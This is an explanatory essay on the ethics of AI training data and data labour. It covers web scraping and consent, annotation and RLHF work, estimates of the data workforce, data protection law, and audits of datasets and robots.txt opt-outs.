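# The Ethics of the Data and Labour Behind AI Systems

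## Where the data and the work behind AI systems come from

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of examples, called training data. People made most of these examples, such as recipe blogs, novels, holiday photographs and answers on help forums, usually for some other purpose. Developers then pay other people to write, label, rate and check material until the system behaves as its customers want. The ethics of AI's data and labour concerns whether developers may use the training data as they do, and whether they treat the workers fairly.

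The answers to the ethical questions depend a good deal on who supplies the data and work, and on what terms, so this section traces one product from start to finish: Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic has described most of the data and work that went into Claude. Where its documents leave gaps, an early paper on OpenAI's GPT models describes how a competitor did the same job.

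### From web page to chatbot

Production starts with scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites in bulk. Anthropic does this with a program called ClaudeBot. Anthropic (2026) gives the collection period for Claude Opus 5 as March 2024 to July 2026. The company writes that ClaudeBot obeys robots.txt "where appropriate" and does not bypass passwords, paywalls or CAPTCHA puzzles. Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner can tell such programs to keep out. ClaudeBot can therefore copy a site whose owner does nothing, without payment. Only the owner can opt out through robots.txt, not the people who wrote the posts on the site or the people the posts are about.

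Anthropic pays for some of its training material. Its *model training notice* lists datasets, including physical texts, that the company buys, gets by agreement or finds openly available. The seller of a dataset need not be the author of anything in it, so payment may not reach the people who made the material. Developers have also drawn widely on shared collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. According to *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), a paper on the OECD's AI policy site, the scraping behind such datasets often took place without explicit consent or compensation.

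The developer then filters the collected material. Anthropic reports using several cleaning methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including deduplication, which removes repeated passages. Software can do much of this work, but people do some of it too. The ODI, a British data policy institute, lists checking scraped material for harmful images or language as one of data workers' tasks. Next, in pre-training, the developer uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Chalkidis (2025) explains in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what six AI projects have published about their methods, that the resulting model writes fluently and has memorised a great deal but is still poor at working out what a user wants.

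Annotation means attaching labels, ratings or corrections to data so that a model can learn from them. Much of it now looks like skilled office work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a Chinese version of a report in The Verge, follows a content marketer given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a job training models for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a long list of criteria for what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

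A computer can check automatically whether a piece of code runs, so a model can improve at coding by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI developers are paying professionals to write criteria that can serve as one.

AI developers pay intermediaries such as Mercor, which pay the workers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91% of it came from AI model developers, and Mercor's main customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

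### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Judging answers is quicker than writing ideal ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this by training a model to produce the kind of answers that human raters preferred. Chalkidis describes how Anthropic used RLHF in the research that led to the first Claude. Anthropic found crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and later on the freelancing site Upwork. The workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and, at each turn, picked one of two replies. Anthropic published a dataset of about 160,000 of these choices.

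Those choices then train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual formula ties the scores r to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time, and a reply that leads by two points should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the raters' actual choices. In the last step, the chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. The raters take no part in this step, so the reward model applies an approximation of their preferences to replies they never read.

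A small workforce can therefore produce a lot of training data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork or Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs to train on. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers. Anthropic wanted replies that were helpful and harmless, and mostly let its crowdworkers decide what those words meant. It also first trained its reward models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, treating upvotes from those sites' members, whom nobody had hired as raters, as a sign of preference.

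Safety training used the same method but reversed the task. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful replies and choose the more harmful of the two. Developers also build separate filters to catch dangerous or abusive text, which requires labelled examples of such text. According to Ankers Brailsford's student report *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Nairobi, has served both OpenAI and Meta. Models have since taken over some of this work. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of principles, and had a model judge replies against it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much human rating goes into a current Claude model, because the later documents give no volumes.

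### After release

Data work continues after a product goes on sale. Data workers increasingly check the accuracy of chatbots already in use and test them for harmful output, according to Silva in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. In her second Mercor job, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Workers sometimes also do tasks that the product appears to do itself. In *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, Rani and Dhir of the International Labour Organization (ILO) mention workers who schedule meetings when a virtual assistant cannot.

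Users also contribute data, and the developer does not pay them for it. Anthropic's notice says that it may train on chats that users submit as feedback, chats flagged for breaking its rules, and chats from users who have "opted into" training. Field, in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, wrote instead that the company would train on chats unless users opted out, and that everyone had to decide by a deadline. The wording alone does not settle whether a user who clicked through without reading has consented to training.

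AI developers usually reach data workers through at least one other company. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of these companies. Some are outsourcing firms, which employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Silva includes Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital in this group. Others are platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, where a large pool of people takes work by the task or project. The distinction is not sharp, and *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists Appen as a platform, alongside Clickworker, Microworkers and UHRS. Microsoft owns UHRS and connects it to vendors that include Appen and Clickworker, so a worker can be two companies away from the one that wants the labels.

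### Four groups of people

Four groups have a stake in this process, and an argument about one often does not hold for another. Data subjects are the people the data is about. Creators made the works that developers use as training data. Data workers are paid to produce, label, rate, check or filter data. Users use the finished product, and their chats may be used in later training.

Creators and data subjects need separating because their interests differ and the law treats them differently. Copyright covers the photographer who took a picture, while data protection covers the person in it. A licence fee may satisfy the photographer but do nothing for the person in the picture, who perhaps wanted it gone. Data workers agreed to a job and are paid for it, so their complaint is about the terms. Users get a service in return for what they supply. One person can be all four. The conversations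 that Katya graded were users' words, and a user who practises English by describing a sister has made the sister a data subject without her knowing.

### How many data workers are there?

The figure cited most often, 150 to 430 million, is a World Bank estimate of the number of online gig workers, who find paid tasks through an internet platform and deliver them online. *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), the report behind the figure, includes software developers, logo designers, translators, bookkeepers and legal consultants in this group. It mentions image tagging as an example of one of eight types of work. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, cite the figure as a World Bank estimate of "data laborers". In the month Le Monde covered the estimate, the sociologist Casilli (2023)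 pointed out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that it covers freelancing as well as micro-tasks.

Even as a count of gig workers, the range is not a margin of error, because its two ends come from different methods that measure different things. For the lower end, the World Bank team collected the number of registered workers from platforms' websites and other public sources. For the 40% of platforms where it found no number, it predicted one from web traffic. It then divided the total by 1.83 because people sign up to more than one platform. That gave 154 million registered people, of whom perhaps 52 million were active (60 million in the chapter's own conclusion).

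The upper end comes from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries, shown to people who landed on dead web addresses or broken links. It asked whether they had done any short online task for pay in the past twelve months. Of the 7,015 people who finished it, 956 said yes. The team scaled this up to whole regions and added 22 million for North America from older studies, which gave a total of 435 million, including 106 million it classed as marginal. Compared with official labour force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, the survey's estimate was within about 20% for people whose main work was online gigs, but more than four times too high for all gig workers together.

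The World Bank figure is also not an upper limit on the number of people who do AI data work, because it leaves out people whom outsourcing firms employ directly in offices rather than through a platform.

Better numbers are scarce. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany estimated in 2021 that 14 million people worldwide had actually worked through online platforms, a more cautious figure that still covers every kind of online job. The only headcount specific to AI is for the United States. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) puts the industry at about 200,000 "earning opportunities" in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. An earning opportunity may be a few hours of work a month. Oxford Economics did the study for Scale AI, as Combs (2025) noted in *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators...*, and reached the 200,000 figure by scaling up the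 company's own data to the size of the market.

Oxford Economics attributes about a third of the world market's revenue to the United States. If the number of workers were proportional to revenue, there would be some 600,000 data workers globally. That is probably too low, since a dollar buys more hours of work in Kenya or the Philippines than in Ohio. Amazon alone advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, though not every registered account represents someone who is working. The true figure could well be in the millions, but this evidence doesn't support a figure in the hundreds of millions.

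### How the critique arose

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005, and through the 2010s researchers studied the people who worked on it. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's 2019 book *Ghost Work* gave the subject its best-known name. According to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), scholars at first treated data work as another form of platform labour, like driving for Uber, and worried mainly that companies were passing off employees as self-employed. Later work examined the whole supply chain, partly because conditions turned out to be bleak in conventional outsourcing firms too. Other researchers studied the data. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, raised both concerns because its makers took the pictures from the web and had Mechanical Turk workers label them. Critics began to ask who was in the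 pictures and what the labels called them.

Generative AI gave more people reason to object to how AI systems are made. Image generators, unlike image classifiers, may compete with photographers, and from late 2022 artists, authors, programmers and news publishers sued developers. At about the same time, reporting on the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI drew wide public attention to the labour behind AI. Data work has since come to include better-paid jobs, and complaints that used to concern people tagging street scenes now come from copywriters and other professionals who suspect that they are training their replacements.

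Critics make five charges against AI developers, and the last two also apply to their suppliers. Missing consent means using personal information and creative work without the informed permission of the people concerned. Theft means copying creators' works without permission or payment and selling products built from the copies. Extraction means taking data and labour from people and places that get little back, while a few firms collect the gains. Hidden labour means concealing the people whose work passes for automation. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of workers who have few alternatives, even where those workers agree to the job and gain from it.

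## What consent to the use of personal data requires

Informed consent is permission given freely by someone who understands what they are permitting. The idea comes mainly from medicine and research on human subjects, where consent can determine whether an act is wrong. Except in emergencies, for example, a surgeon who operates without a patient's consent assaults her. Critics of AI training apply the same idea to personal data, meaning any information that someone could link to an identifiable person.

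### The conditions of informed consent

Consent has moral force only under certain conditions. The *Belmont Report*, which a US government commission published in 1979 after the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study, says that people must be informed, understand what they are told and agree voluntarily. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires that consent be for a specific purpose and that people be able to withdraw it.

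Disclosure means telling people who wants their data, why, and what the risks are. If a company says it will use data to "improve its services" and then trains a chatbot on private messages, its users did not agree to that use. Disclosure achieves little if people do not understand it. Consent is supposed to let people decide for themselves, and they cannot do so when the terms are in a forty-page document that nobody could reasonably expect them to read.

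Consent is voluntary if the person could refuse without intolerable consequences. If someone has no real alternative, their agreement mostly reflects the power of whoever asked. Philosophers disagree about how bad the consequences of refusing must be to make consent invalid.

Consent covers only the purpose for which someone gave it. A patient who gives blood for an anaemia test has not agreed to the sale of her DNA, because her reasons for wanting the test don't apply to the sale. Being able to withdraw consent matters because people change their minds and sometimes learn only later what they agreed to. Withdrawal normally stops further use of the data, but it can't undo a study that has already been published.

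### The argument against training on scraped data

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Using people's personal data for a new purpose wrongs them unless they consent to that purpose.
2. People who post online do not thereby consent to AI training.
3. Developers who train on scraped personal data do not obtain consent in any other way.
4. Therefore, training on scraped personal data wrongs the people it is about.

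Few people dispute that scrapers collect personal data without asking for consent. Defenders of scraping more often argue that there was no need to ask because the material was public. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition tool from more than three billion scraped images, has made this argument, and so has OpenAI.

The legal scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025) reply in *The Great Scrape* that "public" has several meanings. It can describe information that is widely known or easy to reach, or an official status, as with court records that a law declares open. Often it just means "not private", which makes it circular to defend using data on the grounds that it is public. They add that people rely on obscurity. Someone who takes out the rubbish in pyjamas is in public view but can expect few people to look. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1989, when it found a privacy interest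 in a computerised summary of criminal records even though a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up the same facts.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, also rejects the idea that posting amounts to consent. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public comment, add that a website's lack of a robots.txt file is not consent either. This seems right, because a person who joined a discussion in 2009 was told nothing about chatbots and could not have had them in mind.

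The claim that every new purpose needs consent is much harder to defend. How plausible it looks depends on the case.

### Four cases

Suppose someone writes a public blog post about repairing old bicycles. The blogger has not consented to AI training, but did want strangers to learn from the post. A model that learns from it how to straighten a wheel learns very little personal information. (The blogger may still object to a company profiting from the writing, but that is a complaint about creative property.) This case fits the EDPB's rule of thumb that people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. If the post is about the blogger's divorce, the rule doesn't apply to the former spouse, who published nothing.

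The same problem is worse when a parent posts a photo of a child on a beach. Parents normally decide for young children and are expected to act in their interest, but this parent decided only to show the picture to friends and relatives. By the time the child is old enough to object, several generations of models may have trained on it. The EDPB says that data about minors deserves particular care, and it recommends leaving out sites that mainly minors use. That would not exclude the beach photo, because parents post on sites that mainly adults use. Meta's plan to train on European users' Facebook and Instagram posts had the same gap, because it covered only adults' accounts, and adults post pictures of children.

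Some of the worst harm to people in photographs may not depend on training. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users discovered in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok could make sexualised images of real people, reportedly including minors, from ordinary photos posted online. Users can give a photo directly to an image generator, so it does not need to be in the training data. Requiring consent for training would therefore do little to prevent this abuse.

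A woman posts under a nickname in an open patient forum about her bipolar disorder and the drugs she takes for it. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and one exception is for data that the person has "manifestly made public". It is doubtful that asking fellow patients about side effects should count. The EDPB warns that AI models might help to identify people who meant to speak anonymously, especially when connected to web search, and that people may censor themselves as a result. If a patient stops posting for this reason, she and the patients who would have read the replies are worse off, even if no chatbot repeats what she wrote.

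In the last case, users at least appear to consent. Reddit, a large discussion site, began charging in 2023 for automated access to data that had been free. When a platform sells posts to AI developers, it can point to terms of service that its users accepted. The terms may mention the sale, but few users read them. Users who refuse must leave conversations and contacts built up over years, which is a real loss, though rarely coercion. The stated purpose is often vague, and deleting a post does not remove the buyer's copy unless the contract requires it. Solove and Hartzog call privacy consent "mostly fictional" and would not let companies rely on it to sell data for scraping.

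Changes to the terms weaken consent further. In 2023 the video-call company Zoom quietly changed its privacy notice to say that users agreed to AI training on their data, and backed down when people noticed. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned that companies could break the law by applying a changed notice to data they have already collected. The platform's users therefore seem to have a stronger complaint than the bicycle blogger, even though they formally consented and the blogger did not.

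### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps to explain this result. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people who want privacy want information to flow appropriately, which she calls contextual integrity. Each social setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom. A doctor may describe a patient's rash to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

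Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. The terms, which she calls the "transmission principle", might be confidentiality, reciprocity or sale. Changing any of the five features can breach a setting's norms, even if the information was never secret, and scraping the illness forum changes three of them.

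| | In the forum | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | A scraper |
| Recipient | Other patients and chance visitors | A company, and perhaps its chatbot's users |
| Type of information | Symptoms, drugs, fears | Symptoms, drugs, fears |
| Terms | Mutual help | Copying without notice |

Consent is only one possible transmission principle. A doctor reports a case of measles to the health authorities whether or not the patient agrees, and most people accept this because it serves the purpose of medicine. Nor does clicking "accept" make a flow of data appropriate if the flow undermines the purpose of the setting. Under the theory, a platform's sale of forum posts can therefore be wrong even if the terms of service allow it, and scraping public posts can be wrong even if not every reader needed permission.

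A breach of the norms counts against a practice but does not prove it wrong. Nissenbaum then asks who gains and loses from the new flow of information, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Researchers who searched the forum for signs of a dangerous side effect might pass this test. A company using the posts to build a general chatbot would find it harder to pass, although patients do ask chatbots medical questions and may get better answers if the models have learned from other patients' experience.

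The theory gives the least guidance where norms are unsettled. Search engines have copied blogs since the 1990s, and Solove and Hartzog observe that many sites welcome search engines because they make sites easier to find. People disagree about whether AI training is the same kind of use. Norms can also shift under pressure from the companies that benefit. The EDPB reasons that users can expect scraping if a platform permits it and tells them so. But a company can make users expect almost any practice by announcing it, without making the practice acceptable.

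### Does every new use need consent?

Journalism and scholarship show that not every new use of personal data requires consent. A biographer does not need a politician's permission, and a historian may quote the letters of someone who would have hated the book. If consent were always required, people with something to hide could veto such work. The critics' opening premise, that a new use of personal data wrongs people unless they consent, is therefore false. It needs an exception for cases where whoever uses the data has some other sufficient justification, and critics then also have to show that AI developers have no such justification.

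Solove and Hartzog find scraping incompatible with nearly all the principles behind most privacy laws, which include fairness, transparency, consent, limits on purpose and collecting no more than necessary. A right to delete one's data, for instance, is of little use against a scraper one has never heard of. They still oppose a ban, because web search, archives and much investigative reporting depend on scraping, and because a ban would favour large platforms that already hold their users' data.

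Solove and Hartzog would allow mass scraping of personal data only where it serves the public interest, with protections against harm and fair procedures for deciding. A company could still profit, but its own gain would not be enough to justify the scraping. Under this standard, a reporter investigating a landlord could scrape property listings, but a stalker could not scrape a neighbour's photos. The standard is less clear about a general-purpose chatbot, which helps many people and also enriches its owner. They accept that people will disagree about what the public interest requires.

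Scale complicates the comparison with journalism in two ways. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is just automated browsing. Solove and Hartzog answer that nobody could have assembled Clearview's database by hand, so automation creates a new kind of risk. But a developer can reply that a reporter singles people out, whereas a language model learns from billions of passages and its makers have no interest in any particular patient or child. That is a fair point about most posts, but it fails for passages that a model memorises and can repeat.

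Developers also object that nobody could ask everyone. The EDPB agrees that consent would most probably not work as a legal basis for scraping, because scrapers have no relationship with the people concerned and often cannot identify them. But being unable to ask people is not the same as having their permission. The board tells developers to consider collecting less data or using synthetic data, which is artificial data that stands in for real examples. If these would work nearly as well, the inability to ask comes from the developer's choice of method. Otherwise, the developer needs to argue openly that the benefits justify proceeding without consent.

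Consent is also difficult because one person's data can reveal information about others. A user who tells a chatbot about her sister's depression can consent for herself but not for her sister. Models can infer things about people from data on others who resemble them. Once enough people disclose a trait and the habits that go with it, an observer can guess the trait in people who did not disclose it. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority" in a 2014 essay on big data. Individual consent is therefore a poor safeguard on its own, but that does not entitle a company to ignore people who refuse.

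### Opt-out and withdrawal

An opt-in rule allows a developer to use a person's data only if that person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it unless the person objects. Since most people leave default settings alone, the choice of rule largely determines how much data a developer gets.

Silence can sometimes express consent. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), set out what makes this work: people must know that their silence will count as agreement, must have a reasonable period and an easy way to object, and must not face severe consequences if they do. An AI developer that contacts its own users, gives them time and offers a simple switch could meet these conditions. A scraper that has never heard of the people in its data cannot, and robots.txt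 doesn't help them because it belongs to the site's owner. (Whether scrapers obey such signals is a separate, factual matter.)

The EDPB suggests opt-out lists that people can join before collection starts. These would be an improvement, but to join one, a person must tell the developer which accounts are hers. The woman in the illness forum would have to reveal the identity that her nickname was meant to protect. She would also have to do this for every developer, which is impossible for those she doesn't know about.

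The timing of consent matters because withdrawing it after training works badly. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, and each adjustment builds on the last. The effect of one forum post is spread thinly across the model and mixed with the effects of everything that came later, so nobody can locate and subtract it. The sure remedy is to delete the post and train again from the start, which is too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are developing cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to prove that these remove every trace of the data. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* (2024) makes the general point that AI companies struggle to honour data rights because of how the models work.

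A developer can still leave the post out of future models and filter the chatbot's answers. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPB draft, objects that a filter only stops the data from appearing. Search engines, the commentary notes, can remove a result about a person on request and check that it has gone. The objection is sound, though it may undervalue filters. A filter that reliably keeps a home address out of every answer prevents most of the harm the person living there fears. It does much less if the developer releases the model for others to download, because they can run it without the filter.

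### Training without consent in law

Amnesty International's briefing *Unlawful by design* (May 2026) bases the critics' argument on human rights law. Amnesty examined the models behind several well-known products, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's Gemini and the image generator Midjourney. GPT-3 drew on at least 60 million web domains, according to The Good Lobby's *AI's original sin* (2026). Amnesty argues that human rights treaties protect privacy, and that developers violate it when they collect billions of posts and images, often without explicit consent from the people who made them or appear in them. Because the products depend on this collection, Amnesty considers the violation part of their design and calls on states to prohibit the products.

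Much of this depends on what makes the scraping unlawful. Amnesty International's press release *Global* (2026) defines "unlawful web scraping" as the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web, so it treats all such collection as unlawful by definition. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and lawyers usually test this by asking whether an interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A lack of consent is relevant to that test but doesn't decide it. Oddly, the proposed ban would cover chatbots but not a word processor with an optional AI feature, even if both ran on the same model. Amnesty asked six AI developers to respond, and two, OpenAI and Meta, had done so by publication.

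Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and private developers usually rely on another, "legitimate interest". To do so, a developer must pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The developer must need the personal data to pursue that interest, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

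Authorities have disagreed about whether a wish to make money can be a legitimate interest. The Dutch regulator thought it could not, which would have ruled out nearly all commercial scraping. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a tennis association that sold its members' data. Most of the argument is now about whether using the data is necessary for that interest and whether people's rights outweigh it.

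In one EDPB example, a company that gathers public voice recordings for a voice generator, and takes no steps to protect them or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company training a text model generally can if it keeps to freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people to exercise their rights. The bicycle blog would fit the second example, but the beach photo and the illness forum probably would not.

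The best-known court decision favours developers. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a conversational assistant (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court ruled for Meta, noting that the company had announced the plan in 2024 and told users about their right to object, according to Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*. The court accepted that the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors, but found that Meta's interest prevailed.

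The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the ruling convincing, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", as heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports. At the hearing the day before the ruling, the Hamburg regulator had expressed serious concerns about Meta's compliance and announced urgent proceedings of its own, according to CR-online (2025).

The ruling has limited reach. It came in summary proceedings and does not bind other courts. It also concerned Meta's use of its own customers' posts. Meta could notify those customers and offer them a way to object, which a scraper usually can't do for strangers.

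The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October 2026 and may still change it. The American privacy group EPIC urged the board to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal, and to cover data brokers who scrape first and find buyers later. EU governments appear to favour looser rules. The campaign group noyb reported in October 2026 that member states had approved a change to the GDPR that, in its view, creates "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament must also agree to such a change.

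## What audits of training sets have found

The practical importance of the arguments about consent depends on what developers collect. A training set that includes passports raises many more privacy problems than one made up of product photos, and scraping a site is harder to defend if its owner has refused permission. Researchers investigate this by auditing training sets, which means examining a sample of the contents and tracing where they came from.

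### Early image datasets

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined the collections of labelled photographs that researchers were then using to train image-recognition systems. They listed six, ranging from 9 million to more than 300 million images, and put the number collected with consent at zero for each, because the makers had never asked anyone in the pictures.

Prabhu and Birhane found photos in ImageNet that few people would agree to share, including photos taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic photos from beaches. They could easily use a reverse image search engine to identify people in such pictures, including teachers and professors.

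Several dataset makers had relied on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photographer's pictures. Prabhu and Birhane call it a fallacy to treat such a licence as consent from the person pictured, because it covers only copyright. Their example is a 2007 dispute over a schoolgirl's photo that Virgin Mobile had put on a billboard. The photographer had released the picture for reuse, but the girl had not agreed to its use.

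An audit found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels in Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures. Its makers withdrew it after the press covered the audit. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that there were too many images to clean and that, at 32 by 32 pixels, the images were too small for people to recognise reliably.

Withdrawing a dataset does little to stop copies from circulating. DukeMTMC contained footage recorded in 2014 by eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus. It was shared with researchers in several countries without the consent of the people filmed. The university's researchers took it down in June 2019 after the *Financial Times* reported on it, but according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), anyone could still download copies and derived versions in 2020.

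Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or one of two face-recognition datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises their findings, reporting that researchers had used the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in published papers months after they were withdrawn. Derived datasets are part of the reason, because someone who downloads one may never see a notice about the original. Narayanan counts at least 20 that build on Labeled Faces in the Wild in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*.

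Use does seem to decline eventually. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four code projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, where an earlier search had found 21. The two searches may have differed in method, so the true drop could be smaller.

### How owners refuse scraping

Site owners and creators have several ways to object to scraping, and they were designed for different purposes.

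| Signal | Who sets it | What it can express | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site owner | Which crawlers may visit which parts of a site | Crawlers can ignore it |
| Terms of service | Site owner | Detailed conditions, such as no commercial use | Most crawlers take no account of them |
| "noai" tag on a page | Site owner | No use for AI | Few sites have adopted it |
| Copyright field in an image's metadata | Usually the photographer | Who owns the image | Viewers do not see it |
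| Copyright notice | Creator or publisher | Who owns the work | Does not mention training |
| Watermark | Creator or picture agency | Who owns the image | Software often misses it |

Robots.txt dates from 1994, when it was mainly used to keep search engines from overloading sites. A site's owner lists crawlers by name and marks parts of the site as allowed or disallowed. There is no standard way to let search engines use a page while barring AI developers, so the owner has to know the name of every AI crawler and keep the list up to date.

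Site owners commonly make mistakes when they try to block AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of the sites studied had blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but had not blocked its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Among sites that had blocked at least one AI developer or web archive, 91.5% had blocked OpenAI but only 52.2% had blocked Meta. This is probably because owners had heard of ChatGPT, though some may prefer Meta.

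The signals conflict partly because robots.txt is much cruder than terms of service. An owner whose terms forbid only commercial use may write a robots.txt file that shuts out every crawler, including those run by university researchers. The signals also conflict because different people control them. A photographer can watermark a picture that someone else then posts on a site that allows scraping. Other apparent contradictions are deliberate. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers and disallow others because they have licensing deals with OpenAI, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

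Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that bots overall were least likely to comply when a site told them to stay out entirely, though not every kind of bot followed this pattern. It also reports that AI search crawlers and assistants complied more than most. However, according to Chowdhury (2026) in *terms.txt*, the network company Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search firm, was using undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler.

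Cloudflare can block a crawler's requests before they reach a site, for the more than 20% of web domains whose traffic passes through its network. In July 2026 it gave its customers separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and "agent" crawlers, which fetch a page on behalf of a user. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September new sites would by default block training and agent crawlers on pages with advertisements. A crawler that serves both search and training, such as Google's, would count as a training crawler. Cloudflare sells these services, so it has an interest in site owners wanting them. Owners who host their sites elsewhere can still only use a text file to ask crawlers to stay away.

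Chowdhury proposes an open alternative in which crawlers sign each request and state its purpose, and the site's own server can refuse the request or charge for it. But Chowdhury acknowledges that no protocol can control what a developer does with a page after receiving it.

### How many sites have refused

Longpre and colleagues measured how refusals changed over time at about 14,000 websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text collections that many developers have used to train language models. Just under 4,000 of the sites were those that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. Using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, they retrieved monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. They then calculated the share of text from sites that completely barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive.

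That share was about 1% in mid-2023 and between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for news sites in this group. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published names that owners could use to block their AI crawlers, so some owners may have objected earlier but had no way to express it until then.

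Terms of service suggest much wider refusal. About 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use. This estimate has a margin of error of 15 percentage points, and the margin for RefinedWeb is twice that.

The makers of C4 built it from a crawl made in April 2019, when hardly any site had blocked AI crawlers, so these numbers do not show that they overrode thousands of refusals. The audit shows that many of the same sources would refuse today, which matters for developers who still train on the old copies. The measure also counts a site as closed even if it blocks only one organisation. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI, while sites with 4.1% blocked Meta.

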